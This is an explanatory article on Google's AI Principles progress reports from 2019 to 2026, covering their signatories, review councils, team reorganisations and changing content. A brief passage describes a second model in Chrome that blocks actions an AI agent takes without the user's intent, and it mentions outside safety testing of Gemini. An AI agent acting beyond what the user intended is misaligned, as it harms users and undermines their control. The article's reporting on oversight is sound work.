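# Google's AI Principles progress reports and the executives who signed them, 2019–2026

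## What are Google's AI Principles reports, and who signed each one?

Google's AI Principles are the company's published rules for developing and using artificial intelligence. Google issued them in June 2018 and rewrote them in February 2025. Since 2019 it has also published a progress report, roughly once a year, on how it applies the rules to its research, products and customer deals. Senior executives at first signed only posts about this work on Google's blog, and later signed forewords to the reports as well.

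### From Project Maven to the principles

The principles followed a dispute over military work. In 2017 the US Department of Defense set up Project Maven to pick out objects in drone footage using machine learning, and Google supplied some of the software under contract. When the contract became public in early 2018, thousands of employees signed a letter asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel it, and some resigned. At the start of June Google told staff it would not renew the contract, and within days Pichai published the principles.

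Google's *2021 AI Principles Progress Update* dates the company's work on an "ethical charter" to 2017, before the protest, and none of Google's first three reports mentions Maven. Google may well have had a draft before the letter circulated, but the protest probably explains why it published the principles when it did and why they include a clause on weapons.

The principles had two parts, which Google reprinted in short form in the first report, Google's *AI Principles 1-Year Progress Update*. One part set seven objectives:

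- AI should benefit society, with likely gains well above the foreseeable risks;
- it should not introduce unfair bias or make existing bias worse;
- developers should design it cautiously and test its safety;
- people should be able to give feedback, get explanations and appeal, and humans should keep control;
- privacy safeguards should be part of the design;
- the science behind it should be rigorous and open to inquiry;
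- Google should offer it for uses that fit the principles and try to limit harmful ones.

The last objective gave Google a reason to look at its customers as well as its own products. Google's *AI Principles Progress Update 2023* (2023) reprints the objective's longer wording, which lists four factors for judging a likely use: how unique the technology is, how large its effect would be, whether Google is providing a general tool or custom work, and how close the main purpose is to a harmful one.

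The other part listed four kinds of application that Google would not design or deploy:

1. technologies that cause or are likely to cause overall harm;
2. weapons, and other technologies that mainly serve to injure people or to "directly facilitate" injury;
3. surveillance technologies that violate internationally accepted norms;
4. technologies whose purpose breaks widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

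These exclusions were less absolute than they sound. The first allowed Google to proceed despite a material risk of harm if it believed that the benefits substantially outweighed the risks. The weapons clause depended on a technology's principal purpose, so it is arguably unclear whether it covered software that labels objects in drone footage for human analysts. In the longer wording, Google also reserved the right to change the list, and it removed the list in February 2025.

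In its 2019 report, Google promised to keep sharing what it learned, including through quarterly updates to its technical guidance for developers, but it did not commit to a yearly report. In 2021 it wrote that it would "continue to share progress reports", and by 2023 it was calling the series annual.

### Two series of publications

Google has published two easily confused series on the principles, one of long reports on its AI website and one of posts on the company blog. The blog series began first. In December 2018, before any report existed, Google posted an update on the principles' first six months. WinBuzzer, a technology news site, identified the writer as Kent Walker, Google's senior vice president of global affairs.

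Google's *Responsible AI*, a one-year post from mid-2019, covered the same twelve months as the first report and included two of the same case studies. After that, the posts and reports no longer followed the same schedule. Google posted further overviews in mid-2020 and mid-2021, while its *AI Principles 2020 Progress update* (2020) came out that December. The 2021 report must have come out in November 2021 or later, because it covers a software release from that month. Google's *An update on our work in responsible innovation*, a post from mid-2022, lists earlier posts, beginning in 2018, followed by the "in-depth annual AI Principles Progress Updates".

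The executives named on the 2020, 2021 and 2022 posts were each giving a mid-year overview separate from that year's report, which came out months later.

The first report clearly paired with a post is Google's *2022 AI Principles Progress Update* (2022), which Croak and Gennai (2023) presented in *Responsible AI* in January 2023. No such post is known for the 2023 report or for Google's *End-to-end responsibility* (2024), a paper on what the company calls its AI Responsibility Lifecycle. Manyika and Hassabis (2025) presented Google's *Responsible AI Progress Report* (2025) in *Responsible AI* on 4 February 2025. A year later, Richardson and King (2026) presented Google's *Progress Report* (2026) in *Our 2026 Responsible AI Progress Report*.

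The evidence for the early bylines is weaker. The 2019 and 2020 posts are usually attributed to Walker and Jeff Dean, who then led Google's AI research, and the 2021 post to Marian Croak and Walker. Plain-text copies of the three posts carry no byline, and no second source confirms these names, so the table lists them as unconfirmed. No candidate has been identified for the 2022 post.

| Date | Document | Signatory of the report | Signatory of the post | Job title at the time |
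|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2018 | *Google AI Principles updates, six months in* (post only) | – | Kent Walker | Senior vice president of global affairs |
| Mid-2019 | *AI Principles 1-Year Progress Update* | None | Walker and Jeff Dean (unconfirmed) | Walker: as in 2018; Dean: head of Google AI |
| Mid-2020 | Two-year overview (post only) | – | Walker and Dean (unconfirmed) | As in 2019 |
| December 2020 | *AI Principles 2020 Progress update* | None | No post found | – |
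| Mid-2021 | Three-year overview (post only) | – | Marian Croak and Walker (unconfirmed) | Croak: vice president; Walker: as in 2018 |
| Late 2021 | *2021 AI Principles Progress Update* | None | No post found | – |
| Mid-2022 | *An update on our work in responsible innovation* (post only) | – | No byline found | – |
| Late 2022 | *2022 AI Principles Progress Update* | None in the opening pages | Croak and Jen Gennai, 11 January 2023 | Croak: vice president, Responsible AI and Human-Centered Technology; Gennai: director of Responsible Innovation |
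| December 2023 or soon after | *AI Principles Progress Update 2023* | None in the opening pages | No post found | – |
| May 2024 | *End-to-end responsibility* | Laurie Richardson | No post found | Vice president, Trust & Safety |
| February 2025 | *Responsible AI Progress Report* | Richardson | James Manyika and Demis Hassabis | Richardson: as in 2024; Manyika: senior vice president, Research, Labs, Technology & Society; Hassabis: chief executive and co-founder, Google DeepMind |
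| February 2026 | *Progress Report* | Richardson and, very probably, Helen King | Richardson and King | Richardson: as in 2024; King: vice president, Responsibility, Google DeepMind |

Only Richardson's name follows the 2026 foreword in the text of the copy on Google's own site. A copy on a Chinese report-sharing site, under the title Google's *2026负责任AI进展报告* (2026), has both Richardson's and King's names with their job titles, and AI Magazine (2026), a trade publication, also credits the foreword to both women. King's name may be missing from the first copy because software that extracts text from a PDF can easily drop one of two names set side by side. Google may also have changed the file, since it updated the accompanying post on 18 February 2026, the same date that the Chinese site gives for its copy. In either case, King signed at least one version. Text extraction could also have dropped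 a second name from the 2025 foreword, though no other copy or press account suggests that it did.

### Signing and drafting

The 2019, 2020 and 2021 reports are unsigned. They credit researchers for their papers, and the 2020 conclusion quotes Pichai, but none of them credits anyone with writing the report itself. The 2022 and 2023 reports open with unsigned introductions in the corporate "we". Richardson's foreword of May 2024 appears to be the first signed text in any of these reports.

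Authorship is hardest to infer from signatures in the case of the February 2025 report. Richardson signed the foreword, while Manyika and Hassabis signed the post that presented the report, and the two texts overlap. The foreword describes AI as a general-purpose technology that billions of people use, calls the spread of common frameworks "an important part of this evolution", and cites the G7 and the International Organization for Standardization as encouraging. The post makes the same points in the same order and also uses the phrase about evolution. Either both texts go back to a common draft or one borrowed from the other, so the signatures don't show who wrote the shared sentences.

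Richardson and King's 2026 post repeats most of the foreword, with small changes. The foreword describes AI tackling "existential challenges", which the post changes to "major societal challenges". The post also changes "bad outcomes" to "bad outputs". Somebody edited a shared text line by line, but it may not have been either signatory.

Even the first report, from 2019, shows signs of having been assembled from separate pieces. Google announced two project review cases in the overview, but the body has three. One case concerns a research paper on synthetic speech, and a sentence from that case about "arbitrary recordings from the internet" also appears word for word in that summer's blog post. Staff evidently moved finished passages between documents, as communications departments do.

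The reports' drafters are unknown. The 2021 report describes hundreds of Google employees in dozens of teams working on the principles, and it covers subjects from bioethics committees and cloud sales to draft legislation in Brazil, so one or two vice presidents are unlikely to have written it unaided. Among the signers, Gennai is the most likely to have done some of the drafting, because she directed the Responsible Innovation team, which ran the internal reviews described in the 2022 report. She may well have written or corrected parts of that report, but her byline is on the post and doesn't prove that she did.

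A signature does establish public responsibility. Richardson signed the 2025 foreword with her name and title, so she can fairly be asked about the report that follows. Croak and Gennai vouched for the 2022 report in a similar way when they called it "our assessment of our progress". No executive is known to have vouched for the 2020, 2021 or 2023 reports in either way.

### How Google counts the editions

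Google's *Responsible AI*, the blog version of Manyika and Hassabis's post, dates the annual reports from 2019. The count therefore leaves out Walker's post of December 2018. The later numbering is consistent with that start date: Croak and Gennai called the 2022 report the fourth annual update, Google described the 2023 report as the fifth edition, and *Responsible AI* calls the February 2025 report the "6th annual". Google also published something on responsible AI in 2024 but did not count it.

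The May 2024 paper therefore has no number. This fits Richardson's foreword, in which she wrote that Google had published an annual report for five years and called the new document a "paper" that built on those efforts. The paper describes a four-phase process (research, design, govern, share), with examples from the first half of 2024. Google contributed to the confusion by filing the paper on its website as the "2024 update", which a reader would naturally take to mean the report for 2024.

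The report for 2024 is dated February 2025. Manyika and Hassabis titled their post "Our 2024 report and ongoing work", and the contents run through that year. The editions for 2020 to 2022 came out towards the end of the year they covered, and Google wrote the 2023 edition as that year was closing. Because the 2024 edition came out later than this pattern, no numbered report has a 2024 publication date, although Google reported on every year.

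The early reports also cover periods of different lengths. The first covers the twelve months after June 2018, and the second covers the next year and a half or so, to December 2020. Google printed no number on the February 2026 report, which covers 2025, but it is the seventh by the company's own count.

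## What jobs did the signatories hold, and how close were they to the reviews?

Two of the eight executives linked to the reports and posts were directly involved in AI Principles reviews, Google's internal checks on whether a project or deal fits the principles. Jen Gennai ran the team at the centre of the reviews, and Kent Walker chaired the committee that handled the hardest cases. The other six ran research, model development or the division that polices misuse. Their staff advised on and tested products, but there is no public evidence that any of the six decided a case.

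### Walker and Dean

Walker, a lawyer and former federal prosecutor, joined Google in 2006 and has led its legal and government work for as long as the principles have existed. He oversaw their creation in 2018 and then became chair of the Advanced Technology Review Council, according to *Mr. Kent Walker*, a speaker biography from the Internet Governance Forum. The council was the highest body in the review system and could stop Google from selling a product. *Kent Walker*, a 2026 biography from the Global Anti-Scam Alliance, repeats the sentence about his chairmanship but calls the council the "AI Responsibility Council". Google seems to have renamed or replaced the council and kept Walker as chair.

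Jeff Dean was senior vice president of Google AI when the early posts came out, according to TechHQ's *Google appoints DeepMind co-founder to AI team*. The council's members rotated and some came from research, so he may have sat on it at times. His organisation was responsible for a different check, the approval that Google's researchers need before they publish a paper. A quarrel over one such approval became the best-known dispute about AI ethics at the company.

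### The departures of Gebru and Mitchell

Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell co-led Google's ethical AI team. In 2020 Gebru and several co-authors wrote a paper on the dangers of large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, and Google objected to its publication. Gebru left that December. She says Google fired her, while Dean told staff the company had accepted her resignation.

Google dismissed Mitchell in February 2021. Tech Brew's *Google Fires Another AI Ethics Leader* (2021) reports that she had used an automated script to search emails for evidence of discrimination against Gebru. Google said at the time that she had broken its code of conduct and security rules by moving confidential files out of the company. It disputes the common account that both women lost their jobs because of the paper.

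Google's 2021 report refers to one of the departures with the words "after a prominent researcher left Google in the past year". The researcher is almost certainly Gebru. "Left" fits Google's position that she resigned, and a reader who had missed the news would not learn that there had been a dispute. In the same sentence, Google wrote that it had changed its review of research papers to make it more consistent and transparent, appointed HR specialists to look at certain sensitive exits, and more than doubled the team that works on keeping staff. The first two changes strongly suggest that Google was not satisfied with how it had handled the paper and the exit.

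It is doubtful that the new paper review worked better. In Tech Brew's mid-2022 article *One year after promising to double AI ethics team*, Alex Hanna, a senior research scientist who left the ethical AI team in February 2022, called the process "arbitrary" and said the outcome could depend on who reviewed the paper. Google declined to tell the same reporter whether it had changed the process, although it had already announced the change in its own report.

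### Croak's group and the promise to double it

Google put its ethics researchers under Marian Croak the day before it dismissed Mitchell. *Google's A.I. ethics team saga takes another turn* (Grant and Bass, 2021) described the reorganisation as an attempt to stabilise the teams. Croak was a software engineer and a vice president of engineering, according to the newsletter item *Google Overhauls Ethical AI Team*. Her new organisation, Responsible AI and Human-Centered Technology, belonged to Google Research, which Dean then ran.

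In May 2021 Croak announced at a Wall Street Journal event that Google would double its AI ethics research staff to 200 and spend more on their work. She gave no timeline or budget. Late that year Google wrote that her group was "growing to 200 experts". When Tech Brew asked about the promise a year after the announcement, Google would not give a headcount, a funding figure or a deadline. Hanna said of the doubling, "That definitely hasn't happened." Croak answered in a statement that Google was "continuing to grow our teams working on Responsible AI", and called the work "crucial, both for the research field and for making our products work better".

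Hanna's account is limited because she had left some months earlier and had seen the group from inside one of its teams. Google's figure may reflect the merger of existing teams that formed the group, rather than new hiring. The size of that merger is also unclear. Google wrote of "dozens" of teams, while Tulsee Doshi, the group's head of product, put the original number at five or six. Headcounts from May 2021 and May 2022 would have settled the matter.

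Croak had no authority over products, and more staff would not have changed that. Blake Lemoine, a senior engineer in her group, told Tech Brew that teams such as Search, Ads and YouTube were "in no way, shape, or form" required to get ethics reviews from it. His colleagues had to persuade product teams that ethics would improve the product, and teams that were not persuaded carried on. Google had just put Lemoine on paid leave, which might have made his account more negative, but he also thought the company was "heading in the right direction" and named YouTube and Safe Search as teams that did ask for reviews. When Croak signed the January 2023 post, she could therefore speak for Google's research on fairness and safety, but she needed her co-signatory to speak for the reviews.

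### Gennai's team and the Bard assessment

Gennai co-wrote the principles with other specialists in 2017 and set up the Responsible Innovation team the next year, according to her Google biography, *Jen Gennai, Director of Responsible Innovation*. She had previously led user research in Trust and Safety, the division that enforces Google's rules on harmful content and misuse, and had founded a team that tested products for fairness. Google's work on the principles began with about half a dozen full-time employees.

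Her team's powers also had limits. In its 2021 report, Google wrote that it "encouraged" all employees to engage with the review process, not that it required them to. Large language models were an exception, because the Advanced Technology Review Council had ruled that Google should not launch any without a full AI Principles review.

Google released the chatbot Bard in March 2023 to compete with OpenAI's ChatGPT. The New York Times reported the next month that two of Google's reviewers had wanted to hold Bard back because it produced inaccurate and dangerous statements, and that Gennai had altered their risk assessment and removed the recommendation to wait. Gennai acknowledged editing the document but denied softening it. She said she had "corrected inaccurate assumptions, and actually added more risks and harms that needed consideration".

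Bloomberg published a similar account the same month. Windows Central's *Google reportedly ignored warnings before launching the 'worse than useless' Bard* repeats Bloomberg's finding that Gennai overruled her own team's assessment, and adds that she acted with a group of senior leaders, who decided it was "appropriate to move forward for a limited experimental launch" with further training, stronger safeguards and disclaimers. The best defence of the decision is that Google released Bard as an experiment and told users so. According to Digital Trends' summary, Bloomberg also reported that the ethics staff Google had promised to double were "disempowered and demoralized", and that managers had told them not to obstruct generative AI products.

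The assessment is not public, so outsiders cannot check whether Gennai's version listed more risks than the original, as she says, or played them down. It could have done both, by adding risks but leaving out the advice to wait. The two news accounts and Gennai agree that she could change what her reviewers had written before executives acted on it. She had signed the post presenting the 2022 report only two months earlier.

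### From compliance to Trust and Safety

By then Google had already moved her team once. In its 2022 report, Google announced that Responsible Innovation had grown during the year and now belonged to the Office of Compliance and Integrity, which serves the whole company. Google wanted to centralize its AI governance further, and called this "a milestone moment". The move probably put the team under Walker, if it wasn't there already. He oversees compliance, and the charity Evidence Action's undated biography, *Kent Walker*, lists "responsible innovation" among his teams. If so, he oversaw both the staff who prepared the reviews and the committee that heard the hardest ones.

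The arrangement lasted little more than a year. Wired reported around the start of 2024 that Google had split up the Responsible Innovation team. Pichai gave Google's fullest public explanation of its changes in this area in April 2024, in *Building for our AI future*, a note to employees. He wrote that Google had "recently moved other responsibility teams into our central Trust and Safety team" and was investing there in testing AI systems. The responsible AI teams in Google Research, which had been Croak's field, would move to Google DeepMind, the company's main AI laboratory, "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled". He wrote that the purpose was clearer accountability at every level.

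Pichai did not mention Responsible Innovation by name, so his note supports Wired's report without quite confirming it. He also did not tell staff who would now decide whether a project fitted the principles. Google can strengthen its testing of models for harmful answers while weakening its process for deciding whether to build or sell a product at all.

Laurie Richardson ran Trust and Safety, the division that received the other responsibility teams. Her Google biography, *Laurie Richardson*, describes her work as protecting users and platforms from abuse through policies and technology. Her background was more in crisis management and government than in AI research. She had been chief of staff at the US Treasury under President Obama, then Google's vice president for strategic response and a senior adviser to its chief executive, according to *Laurie Richardson* from IFES, an international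 elections foundation. If the reviewers from Gennai's old team did move to her division, Richardson was probably their most senior manager when she signed her first foreword in May 2024.

### King and the responsibility staff at DeepMind

Helen King's title, vice president for responsibility at Google DeepMind, puts her closer to the models than Richardson. She probably reported to Lila Ibrahim, DeepMind's chief operating officer, whose duties include ethics and responsibility, according to the Milken Institute's *Lila Ibrahim*. King shares her public position on the principles with Richardson. They call the principles "the north star standards that guide our research, product development and business decisions", and argue that responsibility also means giving people broad access to AI.

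In August 2026 Google decided to move about 90 people who worked on AI responsibility at DeepMind into Walker's global affairs division. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* summarises a report in the Wall Street Journal, whose reporters had seen an internal email and message-board discussions. The team tested models for nuclear, biological and chemical risks and studied how chatbots affect the people who use them. Some members feared that joining a division responsible for lobbying would compromise their independence and cut off their access to the developers of Gemini, Google's main family of models. Several asked to join research teams that were staying at DeepMind, but Google refused.

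Google denied that the move would affect its safety programmes and said that bringing its responsibility teams together was "strengthening their ability to inform safety for our models and products". This is hard to reconcile with Pichai's reasoning in 2024, when Google moved responsible AI researchers into DeepMind to put them near the people building models. The 90 may not be the same staff, and it is unclear whether King moved with them, though her title suggests that she led the team.

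### Manyika, Hassabis and the posts in late 2026

James Manyika, who oversaw Google Research and other groups, and Demis Hassabis, who ran DeepMind, signed the February 2025 post. Pichai's reorganisation had moved the responsible AI researchers from Google Research to DeepMind, so both men had managed such staff, though from several levels above them. They used the post mainly to defend the new principles.

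Hassabis has since given up daily management of DeepMind, as he and Pichai announced on 5 August in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* (2026). Koray Kavukcuoglu now leads DeepMind. Hassabis told staff that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI as capable as people across most tasks, was close and that it was "critical that we collectively get the next steps right". Dean is leaving to start a company called Discovery Loop, with Google as a founding investor, according to 9to5Google's *Demis Hassabis no longer DeepMind CEO to focus on new AGI role* (2026). Fortune (2023) reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that Dean had given up his management duties that year when Google merged its Brain research team with DeepMind. Walker was still Alphabet's chief legal officer and president of global affairs in April 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Alphabet Legal Chief’s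 Pay Package Dipped to $29 Million in 2025* (2026).

| Signatory | Superior when signing | Latest known post |
|---|---|---|
| Kent Walker | Sundar Pichai | President of global affairs and chief legal officer (April 2026) |
| Jeff Dean | Pichai | Departure from Google announced August 2026 |
| Marian Croak | Head of Google Research | Unclear since the 2024 reorganisation |
| Jen Gennai | Probably someone in Walker's organisation | Unclear since the reported split of her team |
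| Laurie Richardson | Unclear | Vice president, Trust & Safety (February 2026) |
| Helen King | Probably Lila Ibrahim | Vice president, Responsibility, Google DeepMind (February 2026) |
| James Manyika | Pichai | Senior vice president, Research, Labs, Technology & Society (February 2025) |
| Demis Hassabis | Pichai | Chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet (since August 2026) |

### Did the signatures follow the work?

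The executives who signed the reports were mostly close to the reviews. Gennai co-signed the post on the 2022 report while her team was central to the reviews. Richardson's name first appeared in May 2024, about a month after Pichai told staff that responsibility teams had moved into Trust and Safety. King's followed in 2026, after DeepMind had taken over the responsible AI researchers. The timing could be a coincidence, or Google may have chosen the executive whose division was doing the work at the time, as one would expect of a large company.

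Walker is an exception because his chairmanship gave him a say over the hardest cases from soon after 2018, and apparently still does, yet he has no confirmed signature after the first post of December 2018 and no attributed one after 2021. Manyika and Hassabis do not fit the pattern well either. Their post included a change to the principles, which probably explains the choice of two such senior people better than any role in the reviews does. DeepMind's responsibility staff are moving to global affairs, so somebody who works for Walker may well sign the next report.

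## How did the reports' content change from 2019 to 2026?

In its early reports, Google disclosed AI projects that it had refused, restricted or held back, and usually gave its reasons. In recent reports, it explains at length how it tests models and products but names no project that a review stopped or changed. The last disclosed refusal is in the 2022 report. Google has also changed what it counts so often that readers can compare very few of its figures across years.

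### From project reviews to launch reviews

| Report | How Google organised its account | Who handled the hardest cases |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | A charter, staff training and project reviews | Senior executives |
| 2020 | The same, with the review process set out in steps | A council of senior executives |
| 2021 | Three tiers: product teams, review bodies, executives | Advanced Technology Review Council |
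| 2022 | Three pillars: principles, education, structures and processes | Advanced Technology Review Council |
| 2023 | AI reviews as part of enterprise risk management | Senior management; no council named |
| May 2024 | A lifecycle: research, design, govern, share | Not stated |
| February 2025 | The NIST framework: govern, map, measure, manage | "Executive reviewers" |
| February 2026 | Seven layers, from research to governance forums | A DeepMind forum for models, several forums for applications |

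The first two reports focused on the AI Principles review, and Google described its steps most clearly in 2020. Any employee could request a review of a product, research paper, partnership or other idea, and the central team also searched upcoming research and customer deals for risky projects. Reviewers compared the project with earlier cases, consulted specialists and agreed changes with the people building it. If the case was still hard to decide, or could affect several products, a council of senior executives made the decision and could stop the project.

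In 2021 Google arranged the same system in three tiers. Product teams had their own privacy and safety specialists. Above them were review bodies such as the Responsible Innovation team, a health ethics committee and two committees at Google Cloud, the division that sells computing services to other organisations. One Cloud committee examined products and the other examined custom deals. The four senior executives on the deals committee all had to agree. The Advanced Technology Review Council was the top tier.

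The three pillars in the 2022 report were mostly a change in presentation, since Google repeated the tiers in a later chapter. The more important additions were methods for reviewers, who were to estimate a risk by multiplying the size of a harm by its likelihood and frequency. Reviewers also had to consider the harm of not launching a tool, such as one that might help doctors diagnose a disease.

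Google was also piloting a guide for reviewing surveillance technology, one of the four excluded applications. Reviewers asked what the technology was for, whether its user was a government, a company or an individual, and what harms and safeguards followed from those answers. An acceptable use had to be, at a minimum, legitimate, legal, necessary and proportionate. Google applied the guide to Dynamic World, a set of satellite data on land use, and concluded that the benefits outweighed the possible harm. Google did not explain how it interpreted an exclusion as fully in any other report.

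A bigger change came in 2023, when Google began to merge the reviews into enterprise risk management, the system large companies use to track legal, security and other risks. A shared pre-launch process now checked early designs against laws and technical standards as well as the principles. Google referred to "senior-management oversight" but no longer mentioned the council, which Kent Walker apparently still chaired in some form.

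From May 2024 the reports focused on models and the products built on them. Google explained that a model and an application could carry different risks and needed separate assessments. In February 2025 it kept that distinction and grouped its work under the four headings of the NIST framework. A year later it replaced those headings with seven layers: research, policies, testing, mitigation, launch review, monitoring and governance forums. A forum at DeepMind approves model releases, while central experts and product-specific forums review applications.

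The 2026 report also introduces an AGI Futures Council, made up of senior Google managers and members of Alphabet's board. The council gives the board and management "perspectives and recommendations" on the long-term risks and benefits of artificial general intelligence. No earlier report described a role for directors in governance. Google describes the council as advisory and gives it no power over launches, so it doesn't replace the Advanced Technology Review Council.

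The reports largely stopped covering customer deals. In 2020 and 2021 Google described how it reviewed custom sales to single customers. No report after 2022 describes a committee for such sales. Google may well still review them, but a custom contract is not obviously a "launch", and a reader of the 2026 report could not tell which forum would review it.

### Speech, faces and credit

Synthetic speech is the clearest example of a judgement on one project becoming a company rule. In its first report, Google described a research paper on a text-to-speech system that, once trained on a large amount of data, could adapt to new uses with much less. The system could help people who had lost their voices to illness or surgery, but it could also help a fraudster imitate someone or get past a voice lock. Reviewers cleared the paper, partly because the system needed high-quality recordings and partly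 because listeners could still tell its output from the real speaker. Even so, Google did not plan to release such models or the code to make them from arbitrary recordings.

By the end of 2020, several speech projects had reached the executive council, which set a company-wide policy against open-sourcing text-to-speech models because others could put them to "nefarious use". Google had already stated that intention in 2019. The policy also shaped the speech features that Google did release, including a Cloud service.

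Two other cases from the 2020 report ended in partial refusals. A Google researcher working with the University of California, Berkeley, found five ways to fool a deepfake detector. Reviewers approved the paper but withheld the model. Google also built a tool that recognises celebrities in film and television archives. Before offering it, Google commissioned a human rights assessment from the nonprofit Business for Social Responsibility, which warned that customers could use the tool for surveillance. Google then offered it only to vetted media companies and let celebrities opt out. In 2021 Google added that the council had backed Cloud's 2018 decision not to sell general-purpose facial recognition until it had worked through the technical and policy questions.

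Creditworthiness is probably the most informative case in any of the reports, because Google described a series of decisions. In 2019 Cloud's product committee considered tools for judging whether people were good credit risks. It turned them down because the available data and technology could put people at a disadvantage by gender or race, and it confirmed that decision in mid-2020. The deal committee meanwhile rejected many customer proposals for custom versions. Cloud then paused all custom work on creditworthiness until it could reduce the risks, and the pause was still in force when the 2021 report came out. The later reports don't mention whether it has ended.

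Google gave up paying customers here because of its objective of avoiding unfair bias, without relying on any of the four exclusions on its list of things it would not do. The objectives alone could therefore be grounds for turning down business.

The council's 2021 ruling on large language models was looser, because it held up launches but let research continue "cautiously". In 2022 Google reported that LaMDA, its conversational model, had been through eleven AI Principles reviews. The council itself completed two reviews of LaMDA that year and prioritized further testing and safeguards over a quick release. Google released Bard only months later. In the 2023 report, Google used Bard as a case study of gradual release and extensive testing, and left out the objections its own reviewers had reportedly raised.

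### Pictures of people

Google's position on image generators changed within about a year. In 2022 Google explained why it had withheld Imagen, a model that makes pictures from written descriptions. Reviewers worried about deepfakes, pornography and stereotypes, and at first Google blocked all pictures of people, even in internal tests. Staff were disappointed, especially since competitors' models could draw people. Researchers then generated 20,000 faces and found that an existing classifier could pick out the photorealistic ones. Google then let testers generate pictures of people, as long as the faces weren't photorealistic.

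Google still did not release Imagen to the public. Its own tests had found that the model tended to draw people with lighter skin and to depict professions according to Western gender stereotypes. Google was unusually candid in publishing these faults alongside its decision.

By the end of 2023, Google had decided to make photorealistic images of people available, subject to strict testing, filters and classifiers. It had weighed the risks of deepfakes and misinformation against the benefit to small businesses and creators who wanted high-quality pictures. By then it offered Imagen to Cloud customers, some of whom were testing an invisible watermark for its images. Google explained the change but did not report whether newer versions still had the biases that had led it to keep Imagen from the public.

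The same report describes a narrower approval for Universal Dubbing, a tool that translates a video and alters the speaker's lips to match. The same technique can produce convincing deepfakes. Research with the University of Arizona had found that the dubbed videos helped non-native English speakers learn a language faster. Reviewers therefore allowed the tool for research and education, and Google restricted access to authorised partners. The 2023 report contains conditions like these but no outright refusal.

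In February 2024, Google suspended the Gemini chatbot's ability to generate images of people after users received historically inaccurate results, such as racially diverse German soldiers from the Second World War. Google presented its May 2024 paper as drawing on lessons from the first half of that year, but neither that paper nor the February 2025 report mentions the suspension. Google suspended the feature in response to complaints, not because of an AI Principles review, but the episode was the kind of "tough lesson" the company had promised to share only months before.

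### The 2025 and 2026 reports

Neither of the two latest reports names a project that Google rejected or changed because of a review. The nearest case is AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structure of biological molecules and how they interact. Google consulted more than 50 outside experts while developing AlphaFold because someone might use it to make a biological weapon. Google then carried out an ethics and safety assessment, and a council of senior staff "provided further feedback". Google did not disclose the feedback or what, if anything, changed as a result.

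Another case study in the same report covers NotebookLM, an AI research assistant. Google tested it with staff, then with 50 outside testers who kept diaries, then with Americans from a waiting list, and eventually opened it to more than 200 countries and territories. Along the way, Google changed the product in response to users' comments. The case study is useful as an account of a careful launch, but it doesn't mention any reviewer who objected.

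Google's 2026 report describes safeguards in more detail. For Chrome, where Gemini can now carry out tasks on websites, Google built a second AI model that blocks actions the user did not intend, and a person must confirm payments. Google does not say that either safeguard resulted from a review. Four of the report's sixteen pages cover beneficial uses of AI, such as flood forecasts and eye screening.

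The last two reports contain no evidence that Google's reviewers can refuse a project, but this doesn't prove that Google has stopped refusing them. Refusals were never common. In 2022 Google wrote that most of its fairness testers' reviews ended in approval if the product team adopted their suggestions. Google may also have become more reluctant to publish its doubts once it was competing with OpenAI, which would fit the timing.

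The later reports are stronger on outside testing. For Gemini 3, Google gave early access to the UK AI Security Institute and obtained assessments from firms including Apollo Research. It also published a separate document explaining why it judged the model safe to release, using thresholds for dangerous capabilities such as help with cyberattacks. No early report offers anything comparable for a single model. Google has probably moved some of the reasoning it once put in its progress reports into documents like this one, though they cover models it released and not customers it turned away.

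### Why the figures form no series

| Report | Reviews | Papers on responsible AI | Training and testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | "Hundreds" of projects in a year | 79 in a year | Over 10,000 employees trained on unfair bias |
| 2020 | "Hundreds" of projects since the 2019 report | Over 200 since the 2019 report | Over 10,000 employees took a course on the principles |
| 2021 | No total | Over 500 since 2018 | Over 19,000 employees took such courses in two years |
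| 2022 | "Hundreds" by the central team | 166 in 2022 | Over 20,000 employees did puzzles on the principles |
| 2023 | Over 500 | Over 200 since 2012 | About 1,800 employees finished a new ethics course |
| May 2024 | No total | Over 300 since 2012 | No total |
| February 2025 | No total | Over 300, no start date | Over 150 red-teaming exercises, no period given |
| February 2026 | No total | No total | Over 350 red-teaming exercises in 2025 |

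Google's review counts can be compared only for 2022 and 2023. In 2023 Google wrote that it had "more than doubled" its reviews, to more than 500, which implies about 250 in 2022. That is consistent with the "hundreds" in the 2022 report. Google has published no total since, although it has launched many more AI products.

In 2021, Google counted more than 500 papers on "responsible innovation" since 2018, out of over 3,300 on all subjects. In February 2025, it counted just over 300 on "responsibility and safety", despite having three more years of research to draw on. A running total cannot fall, so Google must have used a narrower definition for the later count.

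Google's choice of archive probably explains some of the drop. In early 2022 it put a selection of more than 200 papers online. The 2023 figure, also "more than 200", refers to an online database that may be the same selection. In May 2024 Google counted more than 300 papers across two archives, its own and DeepMind's. Each of these collections may omit some of the papers Google counted in 2021.

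The number 19,000 appears in both the 2021 report and the February 2025 report, but only the first is a training figure. It counts Google employees who took courses on the principles. The second counts security professionals who filled in an online questionnaire about risks to their organisations' AI systems.

The red-teaming figures seem easier to compare, since both come from the same group, the Content Adversarial Red Team. Google gave no period for the team's 150 exercises. If they cover its whole history up to early 2025, the 350 in 2025 alone are a large increase. But these counts measure effort, and Google does not report how many exercises found a serious fault or delayed a launch. Nor can the 350 exercises be compared with the 500 reviews to judge whether scrutiny grew, because a red team tries to make a system misbehave, while a review decides whether Google should build, publish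 or sell it.

### Outside checks and Google's case for the new format

No independent assessment of the reports as transparency documents is known. Journalists have tried to check individual claims, such as the promised 200 ethics experts, but did not get the numbers they needed. The formal checks that Google cites cover parts of its business, not the reports. In April 2024 it announced that Coalfire, a cybersecurity firm, would assess how ready its Cloud AI business was for the NIST framework and for ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI. Google published the resulting rating, "mature", in February 2025. It also obtained ISO 42001 certification for Cloud, Workspace and the Gemini app.

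These checks have some value because an outsider looked at how Google manages risk. But they don't show whether the reports are complete, the counts are right or the reviewers' decisions were good. A company can meet a management standard and still launch a product that critics think it should have held back.

Google justifies the later format by citing scale and shared standards. It argued in 2023 that it needed to build reviews into company-wide systems as generative AI spread through its products. This is a good argument for changing the reviews, because the older process was largely voluntary and a team could apparently avoid it unless the central staff noticed. By 2026 Google described application launches as "reviewed systematically". If this is accurate, fewer products should escape scrutiny than before.

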